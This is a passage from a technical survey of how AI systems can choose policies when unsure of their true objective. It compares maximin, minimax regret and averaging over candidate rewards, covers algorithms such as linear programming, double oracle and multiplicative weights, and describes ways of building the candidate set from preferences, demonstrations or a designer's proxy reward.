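Averaging needs no tie-break to rule out inefficient policies, as long as every weight is positive. It also gives the designer more choice. If the candidates differ only in their rewards, every efficient policy is optimal under some positive weights. Adding a tie-break to maximin doesn't provide the same choice, because it applies only when worst-case scores are exactly equal. Maximin still ranks a policy that scores 1 and 1 on two candidates above one that scores 0.99 and 100. Few designers would want that choice, even though it isn't inefficient in the technical sense.

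### When the candidates are noisy copies of one reward

Averaging looks best when the candidates are all attempts at the same thing. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, consider a system that watches many people act and tries to work out what to do. Each situation has measurable features, and a reward is a list of weights on them. There is one true list, w*. Person i acts optimally for her own list,

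wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ,

where ηᵢ is random noise, independent from person to person.

Their benchmark is a uniform mixture, which picks one person at random and follows her policy throughout. They show that a system can match it by reproducing the average features of everyone's behaviour. The mixture's average shortfall from the optimal policy grows with the size of the noise and the number of features. They also prove that no method can beat the mixture in every case, even with unlimited data.

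The proof of the last claim uses three actions. One does moderately well on two features, and each of the others does very well on one feature and slightly badly on the other. The moderate action is best under the true reward, but noise leads many people to favour one of the other two. With suitable features, exactly a third of people favour each action. There is then another possible true reward under which a different action is best and people still split into thirds, so watching them cannot reveal which reward is true.

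This result averages people's behaviour, not their rewards. If the designer can see the rewards themselves and the noise has a mean of zero, averaging the rewards does better still, because the errors cancel out as more people contribute. A maximin agent can do worse with more contributors, because the lowest estimate tends to fall. Suppose a plan is truly worth 5, doing nothing is worth 0, and each person's estimate of the plan has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. Among ten people, the lowest estimate will typically be about 1.9, so maximin accepts the plan. Among a thousand, it will be about −1.5, so maximin rejects the plan, even though the average of the thousand estimates will usually be within about 0.1 of the truth.

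However, the argument depends on Noothigattu and colleagues' assumption that very large errors are extremely rare. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. With a long tail, meaning that huge errors are not so rare, optimizing the measure can work against the goal. Suppose that 99 candidates correctly score an action at 0 and one scores it at 1,000 by mistake. The average is 10, so the action beats one that every candidate scores at 5. That mistake doesn't affect maximin, but a single mistaken −1,000 would make it reject an excellent action.

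The candidates may also share an error. If none of Alice's colleagues thought about lava, neither averaging their rewards nor taking the minimum would account for it. Some disagreements, such as those between three moral theories, also aren't noise around a correct average. Noothigattu and colleagues say that a policy based on wildly divergent rewards may not represent coherent behaviour, and that learning from people whose values don't centre on a reasonable moral system may have undesirable results.

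### Can the prior supply the caution?

Defenders of averaging have a more general argument that doesn't depend on noisy copies. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that anyone who takes a minimum over utility functions needs a good reason to expect it to work. Once they have that reason, they can build it into the utilities and probabilities and weigh it against everything else they care about.

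Plan A, for example, has the best average score despite scoring −10 under u₃. If the designer thinks that outcome would be a disaster, she should give it a lower score. Any score below −24 would give plan B the best average, so she wouldn't need a new decision rule.

Armstrong also objects that the minimum ignores trade-offs. He considers a system that knows some variables are vital but not which ones. If one possibly vital variable is already below its critical level, a worst-case agent will give up almost any amount of ordinary value for a tiny chance of restoring it. An averaging agent would weigh the value lost against the chance of success. He does grant one practical argument for the minimum, that people may be too clever when they try to write down all their preferences, which would make the cruder rule safer.

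The duality result partly supports his view, because it translates a worst-case agent's caution in any one problem into a prior, but that prior may be odd. *Knightian Uncertainty: A Rejection of the MMEU Rule* describes imaginary Bayesians whose strange priors make them avoid ambiguity as a worst-case agent does, and rejects the rule because these Bayesians seem irrational. The least favourable weights look strange in the same way, because they depend on which plans are available, and adding plan E to the menu is no evidence about what Alice wants.

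The least favourable weights stop looking strange if there is a real opponent, because they then describe what the opponent will actually do. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagines a driver crossing ground where an enemy has laid mines. The driver can't predict the enemy, but knows that the enemy wants to hit the vehicle, so it makes sense to work out the most damaging placement of the mines and randomize the route against it.

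When there is no adversary, the main objection to Armstrong is that nobody has the prior he needs. Abram Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, points out that a weighted average of slightly wrong utility functions is also a slightly wrong utility function. The average may withstand more optimization before it fails, but he sees no reason to expect a difference in kind. Bayesian guarantees usually require realizability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses is exactly true. Even if that assumption holds, a system maximizing the average can drive the true utility function to its minimum. For example, this can happen if the true function has a weight of 0.4 and the other candidates, with a total weight of 0.6, each gain as much as it loses.

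Armstrong replied that this worst case arises only if utility is roughly linear in resources. If the true function falls steeply when something vital is lost, the average falls steeply too, and the system will avoid the loss. Demski agreed that further assumptions could help, and suggested that candidates fitted to the same data should overlap, which makes it hard to do well on most of them while doing terribly on one. That seems right for situations like those in the data. But as the *AISC team report* on soft optimization notes, optimal actions usually lead away from the situations where designers have plenty of data. There the system has to rely on its prior, and the candidates are least likely to agree.

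In *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, Demski makes the general complaint that using a distribution over utility functions moves the problem to specifying the distribution. A commenter answered that specifying a class of adversaries to guard against is probably no easier. Averaging and maximin respond differently to a bad specification. Suppose we add an unlikely fourth candidate that scores A, B and C at −1 and doing nothing at 0. With a weight of 0.01, it barely changes the averages, and A still wins, but under maximin, adding it makes the system do nothing.

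## How is a worst-case policy computed?

The computation that finds a maximin policy must also find the least favourable weights, which are not known in advance. When the candidates differ only in their rewards, and the designer knows how actions lead to states, the problem is a linear program, meaning that it maximizes a linear function subject to linear constraints. Standard software solves linear programs quickly even at large sizes. The computation is harder if the designer minimizes regret, is also unsure how the world responds to actions, or uses a neural network as the policy.

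### The linear program

Write μ(s, a) for a policy's visit frequency for action a in state s. As before, the policy's return under candidate i is

μ · rᵢ = Σ μ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. The frequencies must be non-negative, and they must balance. For every state s′,

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a),

where p₀(s′) is the chance of starting in s′, γ is the discount factor, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to s′. Visits to a state thus equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. Any numbers that satisfy these conditions belong to some policy, which takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) divided by the total for that state.

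For N candidates, the linear program is:

maximize t
subject to t ≤ μ · rᵢ for i = 1, …, N, and the conditions on μ.

The solver makes t as large as possible, and t cannot exceed the lowest of the N returns, so the solution is a maximin policy. A problem with 100 states and 10 actions has 1,001 variables, and each further candidate adds one constraint. Solvers also output a number for each constraint that measures how strongly it limits t. The numbers for the N candidate constraints add up to one, and they are the least favourable weights.

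The method relies on the return being linear in the reward. The return is not linear in the transition probabilities, because changing them also changes the frequencies. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 per step and keeps running after each step with probability p. At a discount factor of 0.9, its return is 1/(1 − 0.9p), which is 1 for p = 0 and 10 for p = 1. At p = 0.5 the return is only 1.8, well below the midpoint of 5.5. If the machine always keeps running and its reward per step is uncertain instead, a reward halfway between two values gives a return halfway between the two corresponding returns.

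A designer may have infinitely many candidates, for example all the rewards that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, Cr ≤ d. If this set is bounded, it is a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The worst case for a fixed policy is then the minimum of μ · r over the set. Linear programming duality turns this minimum into a maximum with the same value:

maximize −d · y subject to Cᵀy = −μ and y ≥ 0.

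Replacing the N constraints in the original program with t ≤ −d · y and the conditions on y gives a single linear program that chooses μ and y together. Every permitted y gives a lower bound on the policy's worst case, so t never exceeds that worst case. For many sets with curved boundaries, the same substitution gives a convex program, which is also tractable. Iterative methods can handle other closed, bounded convex sets, and some of these methods need only a routine that finds the lowest-scoring reward for a given policy.

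### Taking the minimum in the wrong place

The earlier example of two actions, only one of which is rewarded, has a single state. Candidate r₁ gives the actions rewards of 1 and 0, and r₂ gives them 0 and 1. At a discount factor of 0.9 the visit frequencies add up to 10, so the program is to maximize t subject to t ≤ μ₁, t ≤ μ₂ and μ₁ + μ₂ = 10. The solution is μ₁ = μ₂ = 5, which corresponds to the coin toss at every step and has an expected return of 5. Always taking the same action has a worst-case value of 0.

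Running an ordinary planner on a single cautious reward function, which gives each action the lowest reward that any candidate gives it, can fail to find a worst-case policy. Here the cautious reward is zero for both actions, so all policies score 0 and the planner ranks the coin toss no higher than always taking the first action.

The shortcut scores the first action by r₂ and the second by r₁, although only one of the two can be the true reward. In general,

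Σ μ(s, a) minᵢ rᵢ(s, a) ≤ minᵢ Σ μ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a).

The left side is a lower bound on the policy's worst-case value, but it can be far below that value, and the policy that maximizes it can be poor. If we add a third action that earns 0.1 under both candidates, the shortcut takes that action every time, for a total of 1. Tossing a coin between the other two would guarantee an expected total of 5.

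The shortcut of planning for the lowest possible value of each reward is correct when the rewards can vary independently. If the designer knows only that each reward lies in its own interval, one candidate has every reward at the bottom of its interval. No policy can score lower under any other candidate, so planning for that one gives the maximin policy. With a list of whole objectives, learning the reward for one action usually narrows down the rewards for the others, and the shortcut ignores this information.

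Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, measured how much worst-case value is lost by using the per-action minimum on ten small problems. Each problem had five actions and five candidate rewards. They drew the rewards at random, with no structure linking them, and shifted them to be positive. They scaled the results so that the best achievable worst-case value was 1. The per-action minimum scored 0.56 on average, slightly less than the 0.60 from choosing actions uniformly at random, which ignores the rewards.

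Their own method scored 0.91. It uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a system maximizes its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably (the entropy of its choices). They prove that this sum equals the policy's worst-case return over a particular set of rewards, all of them higher than the original. To use the result with an arbitrary list of candidates, they look for a reward r* that lies far enough below all of them:

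Σₐ exp(r*(s, a) − rᵢ(s, a)) ≤ 1 for every state s and candidate i.

The return under r* plus the entropy bonus is then a lower bound on the policy's worst-case value, and the method raises this bound by alternately adjusting r* and the policy. For a single step of the two-action example, the best r* gives both actions a reward of about −0.31. The entropy of a coin toss is ln 2, or 0.69, so the bound is 0.38, while the true worst-case value is 0.5. The method still finds the right policy, because equal rewards lead to a coin toss.

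Eysenbach and Levine also prove that there is always a reward for which maximum-entropy learning produces an exact maximin policy. The reward in their proof is the logarithm of that policy's action probabilities, so constructing it requires already knowing the policy.

### Letting the two sides play

The linear program needs a full list of states and actions. Designers often have a fast planner that finds the best policy for any single reward, and several algorithms call this planner repeatedly instead of solving the linear program. These algorithms treat the problem as the game from the previous section, in which one player chooses policies and the other chooses rewards.

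Training against whichever reward is currently worst can fail. Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions*, give an example with 21 positions, from 0 to 20. The goal is at 0 or somewhere from 11 to 20, and the reward is minus the squared distance to it. If the system starts at 0, the worst goal is 20, so it moves to 20. The worst goal is then 0, so it moves back, and the cycle repeats forever. The maximin choice is position 10, which is never more than 10 away from the goal.

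Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, breaks the cycle by having each player respond to the average of the other's past choices. In the example, after the reward player has used goals 20 and 0 once each, the best response is position 10. Later choices vary but settle towards it. As Eysenbach and colleagues note, Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that both players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium in any finite zero-sum game. The reward player's average converges to the least favourable weights, which in the example are one half on each of the two extreme goals.

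#### Double oracle

A faster method is the double oracle algorithm of McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. Their main example is a robot planning a path through an area where an adversary places sensors. The full game is a huge table with a row for every deterministic policy and a column for every cost function, and the algorithm tries to solve it while looking at only a small part. *A double oracle approach for minmax regret optimization problems with interval data* (2016) sets out the general procedure:

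1. Start with a few policies and a few rewards.
2. Solve the game restricted to these, using a small linear program. The solution is a random mixture of the policies and a set of weights on the rewards.
3. Find the best policy overall against those weights, and the worst reward overall for that mixture.
4. Add both to the lists and repeat until neither improves on what is already there.

To illustrate the procedure, we add plan E to the earlier table of plans. A scores 12, 9 and −10, B scores 9, 6 and 3, and E scores 3, 8 and 9. We start with A and u₁.

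| Round | Plans in play | Candidates in play | Worst case of the current mixture | Best score against the current weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | u₁ | −10 (under u₃) | 12 (plan A) |
| 2 | A | u₁, u₃ | −10 (under u₃) | 9 (plan E) |
| 3 | A, E | u₁, u₃ | 4.9 | 7.1 (plan B) |
| 4 | A, B, E | u₁, u₃ | 6 | 6 |

The answer lies between the values in the last two columns in every round, so a designer who stops early knows the most she could gain by continuing. When the two values are equal, the mixture is half B and half E, as before. The algorithm never had to add C or u₂ to the restricted game.

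McMahan and colleagues found that this algorithm was at least ten times faster on their path-planning problem than solving the full linear program directly. *Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games* (2022) uses the same algorithm with an off-the-shelf planner and a finite list of cost functions. This setup is close to the problem of a designer who has a list of candidate objectives.

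The algorithm must finish in a finite game because it adds something new in every round, but it may take a very long time. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that the number of rounds can grow exponentially in two broad classes of games. In one of them, where players act repeatedly with only partial information, this can happen regardless of how the algorithm breaks ties. These games are more general than choosing one reward from a list, so the result doesn't show that the algorithm is slow for a handful of candidates.

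#### Multiplicative weights

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire's 2008 algorithm has a much better guarantee. They designed it for apprenticeship learning, in which a system watches an expert and tries to do at least as well without seeing the reward. The true reward is an unknown weighted average of k known features, and each feature serves as a candidate objective. Without an expert to compare against, the algorithm finds an ordinary maximin policy.

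The algorithm starts with equal weights on the candidates. In each round, the planner finds the best policy for the weighted average of the candidates, as *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) describes. The algorithm then multiplies each candidate's weight by a factor, using smaller factors for candidates on which the policy scored better, and rescales the weights to add up to one. Candidates on which the policy scored poorly therefore count for more in the next round. After the last round, the system picks one of the policies from all the rounds at random and follows it.

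According to *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019), Syed and Schapire proved that getting within ε of the best possible result takes on the order of

log(k) / ((1 − γ)²ε²)

rounds. Going from ten candidates to a thousand only triples this number. Accuracy is more expensive, since halving ε quadruples the number of rounds, and methods of this type cannot improve on that dependence on ε. A longer horizon is expensive too: raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 100.

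*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) treats this algorithm as one of a family in which the designer can choose each player's learning method separately. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) combines the algorithm with the growing lists of double oracle. After T rounds, the combined algorithm's total shortfall against the best fixed strategy is on the order of √(Tk log k), where k depends on the number of strategies the equilibrium uses, not the number available. In the table of plans, for example, the equilibrium uses two of the five.

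#### Keep the average, not the last policy

The one-state example shows why multiplicative weights ends by picking a policy at random. The two actions tie under equal weights, so suppose the planner takes the first. That action scores well on r₁ and badly on r₂, so r₂ gains weight and the planner switches to the second action. It then keeps alternating between the two. Each policy it produces takes only one of the actions and has a worst-case value of 0, but picking one of these policies at random gives an expected return of about 5 under both r₁ and r₂.

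One can also merge the policies by averaging their visit frequencies and deriving a single policy from the result. Averaging (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives (5, 5), which corresponds to tossing a coin at every step. The expected return is the same as for picking one policy at random, but the system usually earns something between 0 and 10 instead of always earning one or the other.

Eysenbach and colleagues' algorithm uses fictitious play to find the least favourable weights, then returns a policy that is optimal for them. This last step is riskier because a policy can be optimal for those weights without being optimal in the worst case. The step works in the 21-position example, because position 10 is the only best response. In the one-state example, the coin toss is not the only best response, so the algorithm could return a policy that always takes the first action. Eysenbach and Levine point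 out this problem and suggest adding an entropy bonus, which makes the optimal policy unique. In the one-state example, the bonus selects the coin toss.

### Why minimax regret is harder

With a finite list of candidates, minimax regret is hardly more difficult than maximin. The designer runs the planner once for each candidate to find the best achievable value uᵢ*, then solves another linear program:

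minimize δ
subject to uᵢ* − μ · rᵢ ≤ δ for every i, and the conditions on μ.

This is no longer possible when the candidates fill a polytope, because there are infinitely many rewards, each with its own best policy. Even for a fixed policy μ, finding the largest regret means choosing a reward r and a rival policy ν together to maximize ν · r − μ · r. The term ν · r multiplies two unknowns, so the problem is not linear.

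The largest regret always occurs at a corner of the polytope, but there may be too many corners to check. If each of 50 rewards lies in its own interval, there are 2⁵⁰ corners, about a million billion. Maximin over the same set only requires planning for the lower bounds. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) cites a 2009 proof by Xu and Mannor that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

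Regan and Boutilier use constraint generation, which resembles double oracle. A master problem, a linear program, finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret against a short list of rewards and rival policies. A subproblem then searches the whole polytope for the reward and rival policy that give this policy the most regret. If that regret is no larger than the maximum found by the master problem, the policy is optimal. Otherwise the method adds the pair to the list and solves the master problem again. Regan and Boutilier reject working backwards one step at a time because it would let the adversary choose a new reward at every step, as the per-action minimum does.

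The subproblem takes nearly all the running time. It is a mixed-integer program that represents the rival's policy with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. On random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, the gap between the master problem's value and the true maximum regret shrank quickly in the early rounds. But the running time grew faster than linearly with the number of states, and Regan and Boutilier conclude that exact computation is feasible only for small problems.

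A relaxation lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which turns the subproblem into a linear program. Its average error in minimax regret was well under 10 percent. On a server-allocation problem with 90 states and 10 actions, each computation took less than three seconds, fast enough to use while questioning a person about her preferences. However, the relaxation gives only a lower bound on the minimax regret, so the policy's true maximum regret may be higher than the computed value, which therefore can't serve as a guarantee.

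Oh and Kim instead start by listing the policies that are uniquely optimal for some reward in the set. Only these can be the rival in the worst case, so a designer who has the full list can compute the worst-case policy by linear programming. An earlier algorithm by Regan and Boutilier built the list by solving linear programs that grew as the list did. Oh and Kim observed that each policy remains optimal throughout a flat-sided region of the reward polytope. Their algorithm starts in one region, finds its boundaries, crosses each into the next region, and continues until it has visited them all.

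The running time is linear in the number of such policies, but that number can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 64 states and 5 actions, this limit is above 10⁴⁴. The actual count in the largest tests averaged 10,697, because the rewards varied along only four dimensions. A faster, approximate version follows random straight lines through the polytope. It came within 1 percent of the minimax regret in 32.5 seconds, after finding 842 policies. An approximate version of the earlier algorithm took 147 seconds to come within 10 percent and did not reach 1 percent in the 20 minutes allowed. These results are encouraging for problems where a few numbers determine the whole reward, but they don't show that the method would work with a separate unknown for every state and action.

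Problems such as choosing a route are easier if the traveller may randomize. Suppose each road's travel time lies in an interval. For a given rival route, regret is largest when the roads on it are as fast as possible and all others are as slow as possible. The adversary can therefore find the best rival by solving one ordinary route-planning problem, which makes double oracle practical. This argument does not carry over directly to Markov decision processes, because it depends on a route either using a road or not, whereas a policy's visit frequencies can take many values.

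### When the dynamics are uncertain too

If the designer is unsure of both the rewards and the transition probabilities, even checking the worst case of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard. A reduction from a classic network problem shows this. Take a network of places, some of them linked, and a system that moves once, from a start state to one of the places. An adversary chooses the probability xⱼ of arriving at each place j. In every candidate, the reward for arriving at j is minus the total probability of arriving at the places linked to j.

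The adversary's choices satisfy linear constraints, but the expected reward multiplies probabilities by rewards and so contains products of the x's. A theorem of Motzkin and Straus gives its lowest value as −1 + 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest group of places that are all linked to one another. In a triangle, the adversary puts a third on each corner and the expected reward is −2/3. Computing the worst case is therefore NP-hard, because it would give ω for any network, and finding ω is NP-hard. The system in this example has only one action, so the difficulty doesn't come from choosing a policy.

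The problem becomes tractable again under strong assumptions. A planner can work backwards from later states to earlier ones if rewards depend on the state and action but not on where the action leads, and if the set of candidates is closed, bounded, convex and separate for each state. "Separate for each state" means that what is true in one state does not limit what can be true in another. A designer with a short list of complete world models would have to discard the links between states to meet this condition, and the resulting policy would be overcautious for the same reason as one based on the per-action minimum.

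Memory can also improve the worst-case value when the dynamics are uncertain. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, the other does nothing, and the system has no information about which is which. The discount factor is 0.5. The best policy without memory tosses a coin at every step and has an expected return of 2/3, whichever button works. A policy that tosses a coin once and switches buttons if nothing happens gets 3/4. When only the rewards are uncertain and the system cannot observe them, memory doesn't improve the worst-case value, because a policy without memory can produce any achievable visit frequencies.

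### When the policy is a neural network

A large network acts in too many situations to list how often it visits each one. The designer has to estimate returns from samples and use reinforcement learning instead of the exact planner. The averaging that the game-playing algorithms rely on also becomes harder, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour. Eysenbach and colleagues partly avoid this problem by storing the rewards that each past policy earned under every candidate objective. They can then calculate how the average of the policies would score under each candidate and which candidate is worst for it.

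Robinson's convergence theorem still applies in principle, since a computer can store only finitely many networks. But Eysenbach and colleagues note that the known bound on convergence time grows exponentially with the number of strategies. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, every setting of the parameters is a separate strategy, so the bound is useless in practice.

Training a network to convergence in every round would also be slow. Their efficient version trains a single network that takes the weights on the candidates as an extra input, so it can reuse what it learned under earlier weights. They tested it on two simulated navigation tasks with nine zones between the start and the goal. Each of 18 candidate rewards added a bonus or a penalty for entering one zone. In the task with a simple moving point, the method learned a policy with the best worst-case reward, while training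 against the currently worst reward cycled. In the task with a car, which cannot move sideways, neither approach succeeded. Ordinary averaging did not reliably reach the goal with the car either, so the failure seems to come at least partly from the underlying learning problem.

The result also depends on what the system observes during training. In another experiment, Eysenbach and Levine ran fictitious play on problems with five actions, where the policy received only the noisy reward of the action it took. Fictitious play failed to find the maximin policy. When it received the rewards of all five actions, it did about as well as maximum-entropy learning, which needed only the reward of the action taken. The comparison favoured maximum-entropy learning, because the candidates were exactly the set of rewards for which its objective equals the worst case.

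## Which objectives belong in the set, and how cautious does the choice make the system?

Every algorithm in the previous section takes the set of candidates as given, but the choice of set largely determines how cautious the resulting policy is. In the earlier table of plans, adding one candidate with a weight of 0.01 made a maximin system do nothing. The main ways of building a set use different evidence: a person's answers to questions, an expert's behaviour, or an imperfect reward that the designer has already written.

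### A larger set never guarantees more

Let S be a set of candidates and T a larger set that contains all of S. For any policy π,

min over u in T of u(π) ≤ min over u in S of u(π),

because the candidate in S that scores π lowest is also in T. This holds for the maximin policy for T as well, so that policy guarantees at least as much over S as over T, and the maximin policy for S guarantees at least as much again. Adding a candidate can therefore lower the worst-case value or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. By the same argument, adding a candidate never reduces a policy's largest regret.

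Deleting candidates is an easy way to make the guarantee look better, but the guarantee holds only if the true objective is in the set or is a weighted average of its members. If the set is too small, it may fail this condition, and the guarantee may be false. Adding candidates reduces that risk, but with too many the guaranteed value may be too low to be useful.

In the extreme case, the set contains both a reward r and its negative. A policy that scores v under r scores −v under −r, so its worst-case value is at most −|v|, which is never above zero. Adding more candidates cannot raise this value. If doing nothing scores zero under every candidate, then no policy has a higher worst-case value than doing nothing.

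This collapse can happen even when the set contains no exact opposites. If inaction scores zero under every candidate, then by the earlier duality result it is a maximin choice exactly when some weighted average of the candidates gives no plan a positive score. If a designer tries to be safe by including every reward function with values between −1 and 1, the set also contains the negative of each one, so her system has no reason to act.

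### Bounds and answers to paired choices

Economists and operations researchers build sets by asking people about their preferences. *Decision Analysis with Incomplete Utility and Probability Information* describes an early method that uses bounds on the sure sum a person finds as good as a simple lottery, and her preferences between pairs of payoffs. Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, consider all the utility functions that fit a person's choices between lotteries and some general assumptions about the functions' shape, such as risk aversion. They maximize expected utility under the worst of these functions. *Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* (2018) calls models of this kind preference-robust optimization.

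If someone prefers lottery A to lottery B, her utility function u must satisfy E[u(B)] ≤ E[u(A)], which is a linear inequality in u. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that each further question adds an inequality and shrinks the set, which stays convex. Preferring one policy's behaviour to another's likewise gives a linear inequality on the reward, so a list of answers produces a polytope that the earlier linear program can handle.

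Suppose the outcomes are $0, $50 and $100, with u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. If we know only that a person prefers more money to less, u(50) could be anything from 0 to 1, so the worst-case value of a sure $50 is 0. If we also assume that the person is risk-averse, u(50) is at least 0.5. A system choosing between a sure $50 and a 60 percent chance of $100 still takes the gamble, because the gamble is worth 0.6 and the worst-case value of the $50 is 0.5. If the person then says that they prefer a sure $50 to a 65 percent chance of $100, the worst-case value of the $50 rises to 0.65 and the system takes the $50.

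*Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) also fixes the endpoints at 0 and 1. The paper describes this as a normalization that doesn't affect preferences, but worst-case optimization depends on it because it excludes the utility function that is zero everywhere. That function satisfies every comparison, and if it were in the set, no plan could guarantee more than zero. The assumption that more is better excludes the negatives of the other candidates.

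The 2021 paper also describes a second way to build the set, which is to take one plausible utility function and include every function in its neighbourhood. This requires deciding how large the neighbourhood should be. Building the set from paired choices avoids that decision but relies on correct answers. A careless answer can exclude the true function, and contradictory answers leave the set empty. The set in *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) is meant only to contain the true function with high likelihood.

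### Rewards that fit an expert's behaviour

People can often demonstrate a task more easily than they can answer questions about it. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) assumes that an expert's policy falls at most ε short of the best possible return under the true reward. The set contains every reward that is a weighted sum of known features and satisfies this assumption. The assumption imposes infinitely many inequalities, one for each policy the expert could have followed, but testing a given reward takes only one run of a planner to find the best policy for it. If that policy beats the expert by more than ε, the reward is not in the set.

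Their example has two routes and two basic rewards:

| | First reward | Second reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top route (the expert's) | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Bottom route | 90 | 90 | 90 |

With ε = 25, both rewards fit the expert's choice, since even under the second she earns only 20 less than the maximum. The maximin policy takes the bottom route, while apprenticeship learning takes the top route because the bottom one earns 10 less than the expert under the first reward.

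Reducing ε doesn't change the maximin choice here. If the set also includes weighted averages of the two rewards, a smaller ε removes those closest to the second reward. For ε up to 20, the top route's worst case is 90 − ε, so maximin picks the bottom route for any ε above zero. The system therefore departs from the expert's route if it allows for even a slight error by her. A designer who minimizes regret has the simpler option of copying the expert, which never has a regret above ε in the same environment.

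Several experts can contribute, each with her own environment and her own ε, as long as the same feature weights apply everywhere. Each expert adds constraints, so the set shrinks and the guarantee can only improve. In a new environment, however, the system may encounter a feature that no expert did. The demonstrations don't constrain that feature's weight, so the worst case uses the lowest weight allowed (−1 in Huang and colleagues' setup), and the system avoids the new feature if it can.

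The definition also admits a reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that reward. Demonstrations alone therefore cannot guarantee a worst-case reward above zero. The designer must also fix a scale, as in the route example, where the set contains only the two basic rewards and their averages.

### The designer's proxy as evidence

Alice, the engineer whose robot meets lava, has already written down a reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as evidence about what she wants. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy if the behaviour it produces in her training environment scores well under the true reward. Let φ̃ be the average features of that behaviour, such as the number of steps on grass, and let w be a possible list of true weights. The posterior is then

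P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The term Z(w) corrects for weights that would make any proxy look good. In one approximation, the robot reasons as if it had watched β demonstrations with features φ̃.

Alice's training environment has no lava, so φ̃ contains none, and the posterior is as uncertain about the lava weight as the prior was. The robot uses a sample of weights from the posterior as the admissible set and takes the path whose lowest score over that set is highest. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the possible true rewards need not come from the same space as the proxies, so the designer can write a simple reward while the robot considers more complicated ones.

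Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. The robot using the method entered lava less often than one that optimized the proxy as written. This was true even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers for each square. Both robots did worse when the proxy depended on a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains. The robot that optimized the proxy as written did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The robot using the method had to infer the true reward from behaviour planned on terrain the classifier had already labelled, which made it harder to determine what to be uncertain about.

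They also compared taking the minimum once for the whole path with taking it separately at each step. The step-by-step minimum was substantially more robust in these experiments, even though it mixes incompatible rewards, which was the previous section's argument against it. They attribute this to the sample of rewards being too small. Suppose there are two hazards, and each sampled reward has a 10 percent chance of penalizing each one, independently. A sample of 50 rewards almost certainly includes one that penalizes the first hazard and one that penalizes the second, but it has only about a 40 percent chance of including one that penalizes both. The step-by-step minimum can combine the two penalties, so its excessive caution partly makes up for the candidates that the sample missed.

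The method has two limitations that more sampling would not fix. It avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so the robot would also steer around an unfamiliar pot of gold. It also needs a prior that gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would represent what Alice wants.

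### Every reward that correlates with the proxy

Liu and colleagues use the proxy without a prior. They need a reference policy, whose visit frequencies they treat as a probability distribution over situations (state-action pairs). They rescale the proxy to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over this distribution. Their admissible set contains every reward R that has the same mean and standard deviation and whose correlation with the proxy is r. Choosing other values for the mean and standard deviation would not change how the method ranks policies.

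For a policy π, let p(π) be its expected proxy reward, and let

D(π) = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1,

where μ_π and μ_ref are the visit frequencies of π and of the reference policy. D is the chi-squared divergence. It is zero when the frequencies are identical, and it grows quickly when π often does what the reference policy rarely does. The lowest expected reward that any member of the set gives to π is

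G(π) = r·p(π) − √(1 − r²) · √(D(π) − p(π)²).

Geometry explains the formula:

1. Any R in the set equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy.
2. The proxy part contributes r·p(π) to the expected reward.
3. The change in visit frequencies from the reference policy to π is a vector of length √D(π). Its component in the direction of the proxy is p(π), so by Pythagoras the rest has length √(D(π) − p(π)²).
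4. The worst remainder points directly against the rest of the change, which gives the second term.

In effect, the formula gives partial credit for changes that raise the proxy score and counts every other change as harmful. In the text generator example from the first section, the reference policy is the generator's normal output, and the proxy's actual correlation with acceptability is about 0.88.

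| Policy | p | D | G at r ≈ 0.88 | G at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the first answer | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| Always the third answer | 1.25 | 49 | −2.19 | −6.19 |
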